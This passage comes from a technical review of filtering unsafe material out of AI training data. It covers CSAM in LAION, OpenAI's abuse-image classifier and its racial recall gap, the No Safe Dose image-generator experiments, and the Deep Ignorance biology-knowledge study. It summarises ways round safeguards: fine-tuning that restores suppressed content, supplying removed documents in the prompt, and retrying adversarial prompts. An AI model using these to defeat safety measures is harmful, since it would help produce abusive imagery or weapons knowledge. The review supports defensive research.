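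Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on the old version. Thiel praised LAION's work but also wanted "tainted models" withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of these was an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway ML didn't take down its copy until the week of the ABC News report, eight months after Thiel's findings.

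### Toxic pairs in LLaVA's training data

The makers of LLaVA, an early vision-language model, did not filter its training images for safety. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) checked LLaVA's pretraining set of 558,000 pairs of images and English captions for toxic content. A manual check of some pairs had already found toxic images.

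Kanjula and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the images, and it flagged 7,600. They then gave its written output for each flagged image to Command R+, a language model from Cohere, and told it to pick out the truly unsafe ones. Command R+ classified 7,111 as unsafe. For the captions, they used Toxic-BERT, a classifier trained on abusive online comments, which flagged 892 with a confidence above 80%. Together, the image and caption checks flagged 7,531 different pairs, or 1.3% of the set, and the team removed them all.

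Only 472 pairs appeared on both the list of flagged images and the list of flagged captions. The other 420 flagged captions, nearly half the total, belonged to images that had passed the image check, so checking captions separately was worthwhile.

Kanjula and colleagues did not check how many of the removals were correct, leaving that for future work. The second model, Command R+, is a weak substitute for that check because it worked from LlavaGuard's descriptions. If LlavaGuard described a kitchen scene as a stabbing, Command R+ had little chance of correcting the error. Its review also covered only the flagged images, so it could not catch any that LlavaGuard had missed.

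Kanjula and colleagues showed that a small, curated dataset can contain thousands of pairs that classifiers flag as toxic. But they did not train a new model on the cleaned data either, so their work does not show whether removing those pairs makes LLaVA safer. It might not, because the language model inside LLaVA had already learned from a lot of other text.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

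Until recently, makers of classifiers for new child sexual abuse images published almost nothing about the classifiers' accuracy. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. This is the first model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free online safety tools.

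Outsiders can seldom test a classifier like this, because they cannot lawfully hold the images they would need. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that OpenAI worked with NCMEC, which let it train and test the model on access-controlled material from past cases. The classifier covers photographs and AI-generated images, and separately signals whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

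OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on images with known labels, and online, on images that users had uploaded. In the online evaluation, it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. This is a large improvement in precision, but the comparison does not give the existing tool's precision. It also does not measure recall, since both tools could be missing the same abusive images.

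Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that can't be compared directly, because each measured something different. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

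The most troubling result comes from the offline tests, where Rodriguez and colleagues found that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others. If real images resemble the test set, an abuse image of a Black child is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected as one of a child from the other groups.

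The cause isn't known. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate it and show improvement. They caution that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the groups are a crude guide to where the classifier performs poorly. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. The makers of rival tools publish no such figures, so it is impossible to tell whether those tools have a smaller gap.

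According to ROOST, the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Good results on photographs may not carry over to filtering a video generator's training data, because frames from a clip are often blurred or badly lit.

Both assessments welcome the card warmly, and neither is fully independent of the launch. ROOST connected the classifier to its review software in time for the release, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST. But the assessments' main argument, that companies need a classifier's error rates to set thresholds and plan human review, doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent tests of such tools in the card, and ROOST has begun researching their accuracy.

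### Why precision falls in real traffic

OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a test set can look very different from precision on real traffic. The main reason is that abuse images are common in a test set and rare among ordinary uploads. The effect is easiest to see with odds:

odds that a flagged image is abusive = (abusive images / harmless images) × (recall / false positive rate)

Take an invented classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second bracket is then 900, wherever the classifier runs. The first bracket varies enormously:

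| Collection | Share of abusive images | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| Invented stream of uploads | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Web collection with LAION-5B's validated rate | 1 in 5.8 million | 0.016% |

In the last row, the classifier would catch about 900 abuse images and wrongly flag 5.8 million others. A developer preparing training data could delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the collection. The same precision would be unworkable for a company that has to review each flag before reporting a user to the authorities, so companies that check uploads usually need a higher threshold or must restrict the classifier to places where abuse is more common.

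Harmless images also differ between collections. Test sets often include difficult ones, such as medical photographs or families at the beach, because easy ones reveal little about a classifier. LlavaGuard's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Its published recall of 91% and precision of 88%, on a test set with similar numbers of safe and unsafe images, imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the safe ones. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged nearly 70,000 images in LLaVA's pretraining set. It flagged only 7,600 there, including any that were correctly flagged, so its false positive rate can't have been much above 1%. The lower rate partly offsets the effect of unsafe images being rare, and nobody can work out a filter's precision on a new collection from its test results alone.

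Recall is even harder to measure in real traffic, because reviewers normally see only the flagged images. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is abusive and the classifier misses a tenth of those. A reviewer would have to look through about 100,000 unflagged images to find one miss, and would need dozens of misses for a decent estimate. Developers therefore measure recall on test sets and hope the result carries over to real traffic. The gap between racial groups in OpenAI's tests may not carry over either, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

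### Harmless images that filters remove

False positives damage training data mainly because they tend to cluster. Losing a random 5% of a very large collection would make hardly any difference. When OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data in 2022, however, captions containing "woman" became 14% less frequent, while captions containing "man" became 6% less frequent.

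OpenAI suspected two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, and more likely to label an image sexual because it showed a woman. Counting words in captions can't separate the two causes, because it shows how many images were removed but not whether those removals were correct.

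If the two words had been equally common before filtering, filtering would have left about 91 captions with "woman" for every 100 with "man". That is a modest change, but some outputs changed substantially. For the prompt "a ceo", a version of the earlier generator GLIDE trained on unfiltered data already produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced men almost exclusively. Losses in particular kinds of picture can be much larger than the average for a common word, which may explain this result, though OpenAI did not trace its cause.

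To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrated the idea with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats and one third show dogs. A generator trained on them would produce too many cats. Counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

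With real data, nobody knows in advance which groups a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. It then gave each remaining image this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left after filtering is counted as four to make up for those removed.

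The formula gives the right weights for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog's weight is (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. A cat's weight is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal split in the unfiltered data.

OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak, using a single simple layer on top of a small version of CLIP. A powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule. It would then have given every remaining image the same weight, because filtering makes all the remaining images more common by the same factor, and the weights would have been useless. A weaker classifier detects only broad patterns, such as a shortage of pictures of women, and raises the weight of the whole group.

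After reweighting, the changes of 14% and 6% shrank to about 1% each, with one word slightly rarer than in the unfiltered data and the other slightly more common. The frequencies of most other words OpenAI checked improved too, though it acknowledged that word counts are only a proxy for what a model draws. OpenAI also fine-tuned its filtered model with the new weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier.

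Reweighting can make the surviving images count for more, but it can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If a filter deleted every photograph of breastfeeding, there would be none left to reweight. Reweighting also doesn't correct biases in the original data. A generator that matched the unfiltered collection perfectly would still draw more male chief executives than female ones.

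OpenAI's abuse classifier misses too many images of one racial group, the opposite error to that of DALL·E 2's filters, which removed too many images of another group. Reweighting the training data would not correct the classifier's error, because the missed images would still be in the dataset. The classifier itself has to be improved with better training examples, or its threshold lowered where it is weak.

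### How reliable the labels are

Every error rate depends on which labels are treated as correct. In the sample that Helff and colleagues checked, human reviewers agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings. The other 12% count as the model's mistakes, but other reviewers might have agreed with its ratings of borderline images.

Even expert lists of illegal images depend on what their makers choose to include. The Internet Watch Foundation first gave LAION 1.5 million image hashes. A month later LAION asked for a broader selection, which included images that the foundation did not class as self-evident and grids of several pictures, and received 2.2 million. The number of matching images rose from 11 to 17. Although neither list was wrong, a developer measuring recall would have got different results from each.

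People may also disagree because they know different things. Suppose ten people label a picture containing an obscure hate symbol, and only the two who belong to the targeted group recognise it. A majority vote records the picture as safe, and a classifier trained on that label learns to let such pictures through. Hiring more labellers won't help if the proportions stay the same. The developer would have to keep the individual votes and look for images on which one group consistently differs from the rest. The developer would still have to decide whose judgement the policy should follow.

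Using a model as the judge avoids some of the expense of human labelling, but a model that both filters the training data and checks the results is likely to repeat its mistakes. An image that LlavaGuard wrongly labels as safe stays in the training set, and LlavaGuard will probably label a similar generated image as safe too. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the LLaVA audit, Command R+ rejected 489 of LlavaGuard's 7,600 flags, but it relied on LlavaGuard's own account of each image, so its agreement on the other 7,111 is weak evidence that those images were toxic. Judges also differ in strictness, by a factor of two in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues.

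People therefore still have to look at some of the images, which can harm them. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that investigators who see large amounts of traumatic material risk harm to their mental health, and that classifiers can protect them by reducing how much they must view. Each viewing also harms the children in the pictures again.

Better precision gives reviewers only part of that protection. If an older tool flags 1,000 images, of which 100 show abuse, a tool with the improvement OpenAI reports would flag 520, including the same 100. Reviewers would have about half as much work but would see just as much abuse. Hash matching can reduce the amount of abuse they see, because nobody has to look again at copies of an image that someone has already verified.

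Researchers can also avoid viewing the images, as Thiel and LAION did, but their results are then less certain. LAION removed 2,236 links without opening them, so it could not determine how many still led to an illegal image.

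## How far does filtering change what image generators produce?

A developer can measure a filter's effect by training the same generator twice, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered. OpenAI did this in 2022 with its pair of GLIDE models but published no figures. Friedrich and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind in *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026 and revised that November. They varied the contamination rate and the size of the training set, then counted the unsafe images generated.

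### The experiment

All the models in the main experiment have the same design, a version of Photoroom's image generator PRX with 1.2 billion parameters. The team left the ready-made text encoder, T5-Gemma, unchanged and trained the rest of each model from scratch for 100,000 steps, with 256 images in each step.

The training images came from three public collections of synthetic images made with FLUX, Midjourney and similar tools. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, a natural contamination rate of 1.2%. The team removed the flagged images to reach 0%, and repeated the flagged images to reach 5% and 9.6%. They also drew smaller sets at random.

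Each finished model then produced images for 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial (1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories). A substantial share of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so they reflect some real behaviour. LlavaGuard assessed the images, and three other classifiers (Llama Guard 3 Vision, ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker) assessed them again.

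| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe output rate, all prompts | Adversarial prompts only | Harmless prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
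| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Among the four large training sets, unsafe output rises quickly at first and then levels off. Going from 0% to 1.2% contamination adds 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula, in which p is the contamination rate and q the unsafe output rate, both in percent:

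q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

According to this formula, unsafe output would never exceed about 27%, and half of the possible increase would occur by a contamination rate of 1.2%. The formula fits the results well, but it has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four contamination rates, so a good fit was almost guaranteed.

A later run at 0.6% contamination is more informative. On a smaller set of 4,000 prompts, that model's unsafe output rate was 18.4%, compared with 15.6% at 0% contamination and 20.0% at 1.2%. Halving the contamination from 1.2% therefore lowered the rate by 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for removing all of it. Given the sampling error, halving could really provide half the benefit of full removal, but a filter with poor recall clearly loses much of that benefit.

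Harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, regardless of what the training data contained. OpenAI warned in 2022 that a model trained on unfiltered data might return explicit images even for innocent requests. This experiment found no sign of that, although 1,000 prompts are too few to reveal a rare failure.

### Does the share or the number of unsafe images matter?

If a filter leaves one unsafe image in every thousand, a collection of a billion images will still contain a million unsafe ones, ten times as many as a collection of 100 million. Developers with larger collections therefore need stricter filters if a model's behavior depends on the number of unsafe images, but not if it depends on their share of the collection.

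The number and the share of unsafe images in a training set usually rise together, so Friedrich and colleagues built sets that separate them. They kept the share at 1.2% and cut the set from 7.9 million images to 1 million, which reduced the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,000. Unsafe output was 21.5% instead of 20.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million, the share rose to 9.6% and unsafe output rose to 26.2%. Both comparisons suggest that the share matters more than the number. The set of 100,000 images fits this pattern less well, perhaps because it had too little variety to train a good model.

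The total number of times a model trained on unsafe images could explain the results as well as their share of the training set does, because every model trained for the same number of steps. Each went through 25.6 million images, counting repeats, regardless of the size of its training set. An image in the 1 million set therefore came up about 26 times, and an image in the 7.9 million set about three times. The model with 9.6% contamination trained on unsafe images roughly 2.5 million times, compared with 310,000 times for the model with 1.2%.

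To check, the team trained the model with 0.6% contamination for twice as long, so that it encountered unsafe images as often as the 1.2% model had. Its unsafe output stayed at about 18.4% instead of rising towards 20.0%. This suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than the number of encounters, but the evidence comes from one model and the gap is small. Friedrich and colleagues now limit their claim to models with a fixed amount of training.

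### What a developer gains

A developer who filters a collection from the natural contamination rate of 1.2% down to 0% would see a drop on adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, or about a fifth. The paper emphasises a larger drop, from 28.2% at 5% contamination to 18.3% at 0%, or about a third, but the researchers created the 5% set by repeating unsafe images.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide. When the team later ran LlavaGuard on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, it flagged 0.9%, close to the natural rate in the synthetic images. But those photographs came from curated collections, and a raw web crawl could have a considerably higher rate.

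Filtering appears to reduce unsafe output modestly. Friedrich and colleagues trained four more models on the unfiltered set and four more on the filtered set, changing only the random starting point, and generated images from each model five times. Unsafe output averaged 21.8% without filtering and 17.7% with it. The highest of the 25 filtered results, 20.1%, was below the lowest unfiltered one, 20.6%. For each kind of model, the published table has the same five figures in its first row and first column, which looks like a copying mistake, but the remaining figures show the same gap.

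The filtered models' average unsafe output rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. A model's random starting point can therefore matter as much as the filter, and a difference of two or three points between two single models calls for caution. Model size made little difference. A version with 3.6 billion parameters had an unsafe output rate of 16.3% with filtering and 19.7% without.

The team found no consistent decline in image quality after filtering, using standard scores for how closely the generated images resemble real ones, how well they match their prompts, and how much people would like them. This is unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the images. Average scores can also hide losses in particular subjects, such as the shortage of women that OpenAI found after filtering. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev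 and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without a much broader filter, and found that it gave limited protection and made some related, harmless subjects harder to generate.

### Why do unsafe images remain?

The filtered model still produced an image that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe for 18.3% of adversarial prompts. To test whether images missed by the filter were responsible, Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter training set containing only images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, but unsafe output across all prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since filtered models vary by several points from one run to the next. Missed images can't account for the remaining unsafe output. Only 1% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by a majority of the other three classifiers.

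The team also suspected that the synthetic training images contributed to the unsafe output, so it trained a model on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe. Unsafe output rose to 23.1%. This may be because the companies behind FLUX and Midjourney had already filtered their own training data, which would make their models' images tamer than photographs. Filtered photographs can therefore still lead to a lot of unsafe output. The team did not train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the size of the benefit from filtering is known only for synthetic images.

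Some of the remainder is probably classifier error. A quarter of the way through training, when the images were still crude, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the output from each model, filtered and unfiltered. In a separate test, it also flagged images that had broken down into visual artefacts, so it seems to misclassify some malformed images as harmful. But the other three classifiers also flagged images from the filtered model as unsafe, at rates between 9.2% and 19.3%, so error is unlikely to explain the whole remainder.

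#### The text encoder

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the remainder mainly on the text encoder, which had learned from its own web data before the experiment. They had retrained the generator with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to make it less able to represent unsafe content.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, unfiltered data (1.2%) | Unsafe output, filtered data (0%) |
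|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering helped by about the same amount with every encoder, but changing the encoder helped more. With unfiltered data, the rate of unsafe output was 5.5 percentage points lower with SafeCLIP than with ordinary CLIP, while filtering lowered CLIP's rate by 3.8 points. Using SafeCLIP and filtering together cut the rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. Developers have to choose the encoder early because they can't easily replace it once pretraining has begun.

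These results don't prove that the encoder causes the remaining unsafe output. An encoder that represents "blood" poorly will make bloody pictures rarer even if the generator can draw them. For the revised version, the team looked for the cause inside T5-Gemma. They took the average encoding of 400 unsafe prompts, subtracted the average for 400 safe ones, and treated the difference as an "unsafe direction", which they removed from the encoded prompts before generating images.

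The change did not reduce unsafe output, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. Friedrich and colleagues dropped their earlier conclusion and now point to the generator itself, although the encoder could still contribute in a way that a single direction does not capture.

#### Combining harmless parts

Their current explanation is that the generator combines parts of harmless images into harmful ones. It might learn about knives from cooking pictures, red liquid from paint, and frightened faces from film stills, then put them together when a prompt asks for a stabbing. Black Forest Labs gives a similar reason for filtering out legal nudity.

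Experiments with harmless subjects show that image generators can, within limits, combine features they have only seen separately. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on simple shapes and left out certain pairings, such as one shape in one colour. Models trained on three quarters of the colour-shape pairings drew all the missing ones correctly. When the number of images was fixed, adding new pairings helped, but adding more examples of the same pairings did not. The models were much worse at going beyond the range they had seen. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels got only about half of the sizes outside that range right.

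*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) found that models get worse at generating new pairings as more pairings are missing from their training data. The models did best with new pairings of objects and colours, and worst with new pairings of colours and spatial positions. When asked for two everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, they often drew only one.

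These findings make the explanation plausible. A filter that removes 1.2% of nearly 8 million varied images leaves most harmless pairings in place, and generators recombine things well under those conditions. The findings also suggest that some harmful images should be harder to assemble than others. A familiar object in an unusual colour should be easy, while a particular arrangement of several people should be difficult. But the small models in these experiments drew spheres, cubes and laptops, and nobody knows how closely the results carry over to violence or nudity.

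The parts that a generator combines may also not all be harmless. Helff and colleagues wrote LlavaGuard's policy to allow educational and medical nudity. A training set with a contamination rate of 0% can therefore still contain naked bodies, and a generator could produce an unsafe image just by putting one in a different setting.

For now, the explanation rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives. Friedrich and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would also remove one of the harmless ingredients, such as every picture of a knife, and check whether violent output fell.

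Whether the filtered model produces an unsafe image depends heavily on chance. When it generated 16 images for each of 256 test prompts, about 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 40% gave one on some attempts, and 2% gave one every time. Only about 16% of the individual images were unsafe, but more than 40% of the prompts produced at least one within 16 attempts, so someone who wants a forbidden picture can improve their odds by trying again.

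### Which kinds of harm filtering reduces

Nudity and sexual content account for about two thirds of the reduction in unsafe images that filtering achieved at the natural contamination rate. The table gives the share of all 10,000 generated images that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Output, filtered (0%) | Output, unfiltered (1.2%) | Output at 9.6% contamination |
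|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
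| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Filtering cut nudity in generated images by 40% but violence by only 9%. Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of images removed from the training data, yet removing them reduced generated images in that category by less than one percentage point. The most common kind of unsafe image may therefore not be the one most worth filtering.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that filtering works best for things with a definite appearance, such as naked bodies, and does little for hate and self-harm, which depend on context. Across their seven training sets, output in those two categories was not clearly related to how contaminated the training data was. They recommend strict filtering for visually explicit categories and other safeguards for the rest.

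Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that only about 200 of the 96,000 unsafe training images showed self-harm, so removing them could hardly have made a difference. To build the sets with 5% and 9.6% contamination, the team added equal numbers of images from each category, which made the rare categories far more common. The share of outputs showing self-harm rose from 0.18% at the natural rate to 0.60% at 9.6% contamination, and the share showing hate rose from 0.45% to 1.21%. Training images in both categories seem to affect output once there are enough of them, so filtering out hateful images might help in a dataset that contains more of them than this one.

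### Fine-tuning removes much of the benefit

After pretraining an image generator, developers usually fine-tune it before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 such pictures that all four classifiers rated safe.

Unsafe output rose in every model after fine-tuning. The filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the unfiltered model's original 20.6%. The unfiltered model's rate rose to 26.6%. The paper points out that the gap between the models with 0% and 9.6% contamination narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But for a developer starting at the natural contamination rate, fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the benefit of filtering, as the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

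The team suggests that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a generator more capable and realistic, which would make its harmful pictures more recognisable. The increase did not depend on the text encoder. In a shorter round of fine-tuning, the rate for the filtered model with SafeCLIP rose from 9.2% to 18.6%, though it stayed well below the 24.5% reached by the filtered model with T5-Gemma.

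Other researchers have seen similar reversals in models that had learned to draw harmful content before their developers suppressed it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that suppressed content can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless images, sometimes after very few steps. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress unsafe content, which reduced unsafe images in their test from 10 to 2. Fine-tuning partly undid the edit, and FLUX showed the same pattern. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, tests for this problem because users can weaken a model's safety unintentionally.

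A suppressed model still contains what it learned about harmful images, and fine-tuning can bring it back. The result in *No Safe Dose* is more surprising because the filtered model had seen no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe during training or fine-tuning. This is more evidence that generators can assemble unsafe images from safe material.

Friedrich and colleagues did not test training on human or AI feedback. They leave for future work whether it would reduce the benefit of filtering in the same way or make the model safer.

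### Are newer models less safe?

The team also compared open-weight generators from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022) to FLUX.2 and Z-Image. Newer models tended to produce more unsafe images. The rate for nudity stayed fairly flat, while the rate for self-harm rose.

The models differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show that developers have become careless about their training data. Newer generators follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so an adversarial prompt is more likely to produce a recognisable result. Developers may also be filtering out nudity but not other categories, which would fit the difference between the nudity and self-harm results.

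Developers' policies also differ in scope. Black Forest Labs concentrates on CSAM and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. In tests it commissioned from Cinder, its FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Those tests covered only these two kinds of image, so a model could do very well in them and still produce plenty of gore, which LlavaGuard's nine categories cover.

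Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which provided some of the computing power for the study. The argument that a model can be safe under a narrow policy and look unsafe under a broad one is reasonable, but the company has an interest in it. The comparison doesn't favor the company's products, and its FLUX.2 is among the newer models with higher rates. Researchers can apply for access to the team's trained models, generated images and safety labels to check the main experiment.

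## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of models that reason?

When a model answers questions, the harm usually comes from the information it gives, such as how to grow a virus or break into a computer. Most vision-language models contain a language model, so much of their knowledge comes from text. A developer could remove every photograph of laboratory equipment from the training images and still have a model trained on thousands of biology papers.

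Most experiments on removing dangerous text have used text-only models. The main exception is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also accepts images, but its developer measured the effect of filtering with a hacking test made up of code.

### Filtering out biology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, could not process images, and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

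The filter starts with a list of 6,178 scientific terms. To build the list, the team had a language model extract keywords from papers on risky areas of biology, then dropped the keywords that were too common in ordinary biology papers. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. The others could go to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

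In a stronger version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms. On labelled test documents, the word list had a recall of 98%, but only about half of the documents it flagged were about the risky topics.

To measure the models' knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. In a second test, the team hid the list of options from the models and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

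| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing on the multiple-choice test, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. Shortcuts may still have raised the multiple-choice scores, so the test without options is probably the better measure of the models' knowledge. General ability hardly changed, even though the filters removed a lot of harmless text.

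The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with, so these results don't show how well a much larger model could work out the missing facts from what remains.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed. They trained for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on 24,453 papers from the collection behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models gained some of the knowledge but still scored below the original unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work.

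The team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. A small amount of fine-tuning on the biology papers undid it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also undid it, but did not improve the filtered models' scores. In image generators, however, Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless pictures removed most of the benefit of filtering. One possible reason is that an image generator can assemble a violent scene from harmless parts more easily than a language model can assemble a specific fact about a virus from articles on other subjects.

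The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which many attackers could afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, but think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous documents might take more expertise.

Filtering offers much less protection when a user supplies the missing information. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the relevant abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

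This weakness matters more as models gain the ability to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find a document can also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the user is a novice who needs the document explained. The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the risky material and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that material.

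The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by training models on papers rewritten to be full of errors. This often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by comparing models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered documents. Accuracy on weapons-related questions was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filter had no significant effect on the harmless skills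 tested, including general chemistry and biology.

Both descriptions are correct, but the filtered model kept two thirds of its advantage. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

They also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Of the six methods they tried, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written policy and asking it to flag violations worked best for sorting model-written test documents. But when they added this check to their main filter, a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, the combination slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. Real web pages probably differed too much from the test documents.

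Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may lose less useful material. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tests this approach using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With the filter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine to the same level as without it, but the model retained related skills.

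### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

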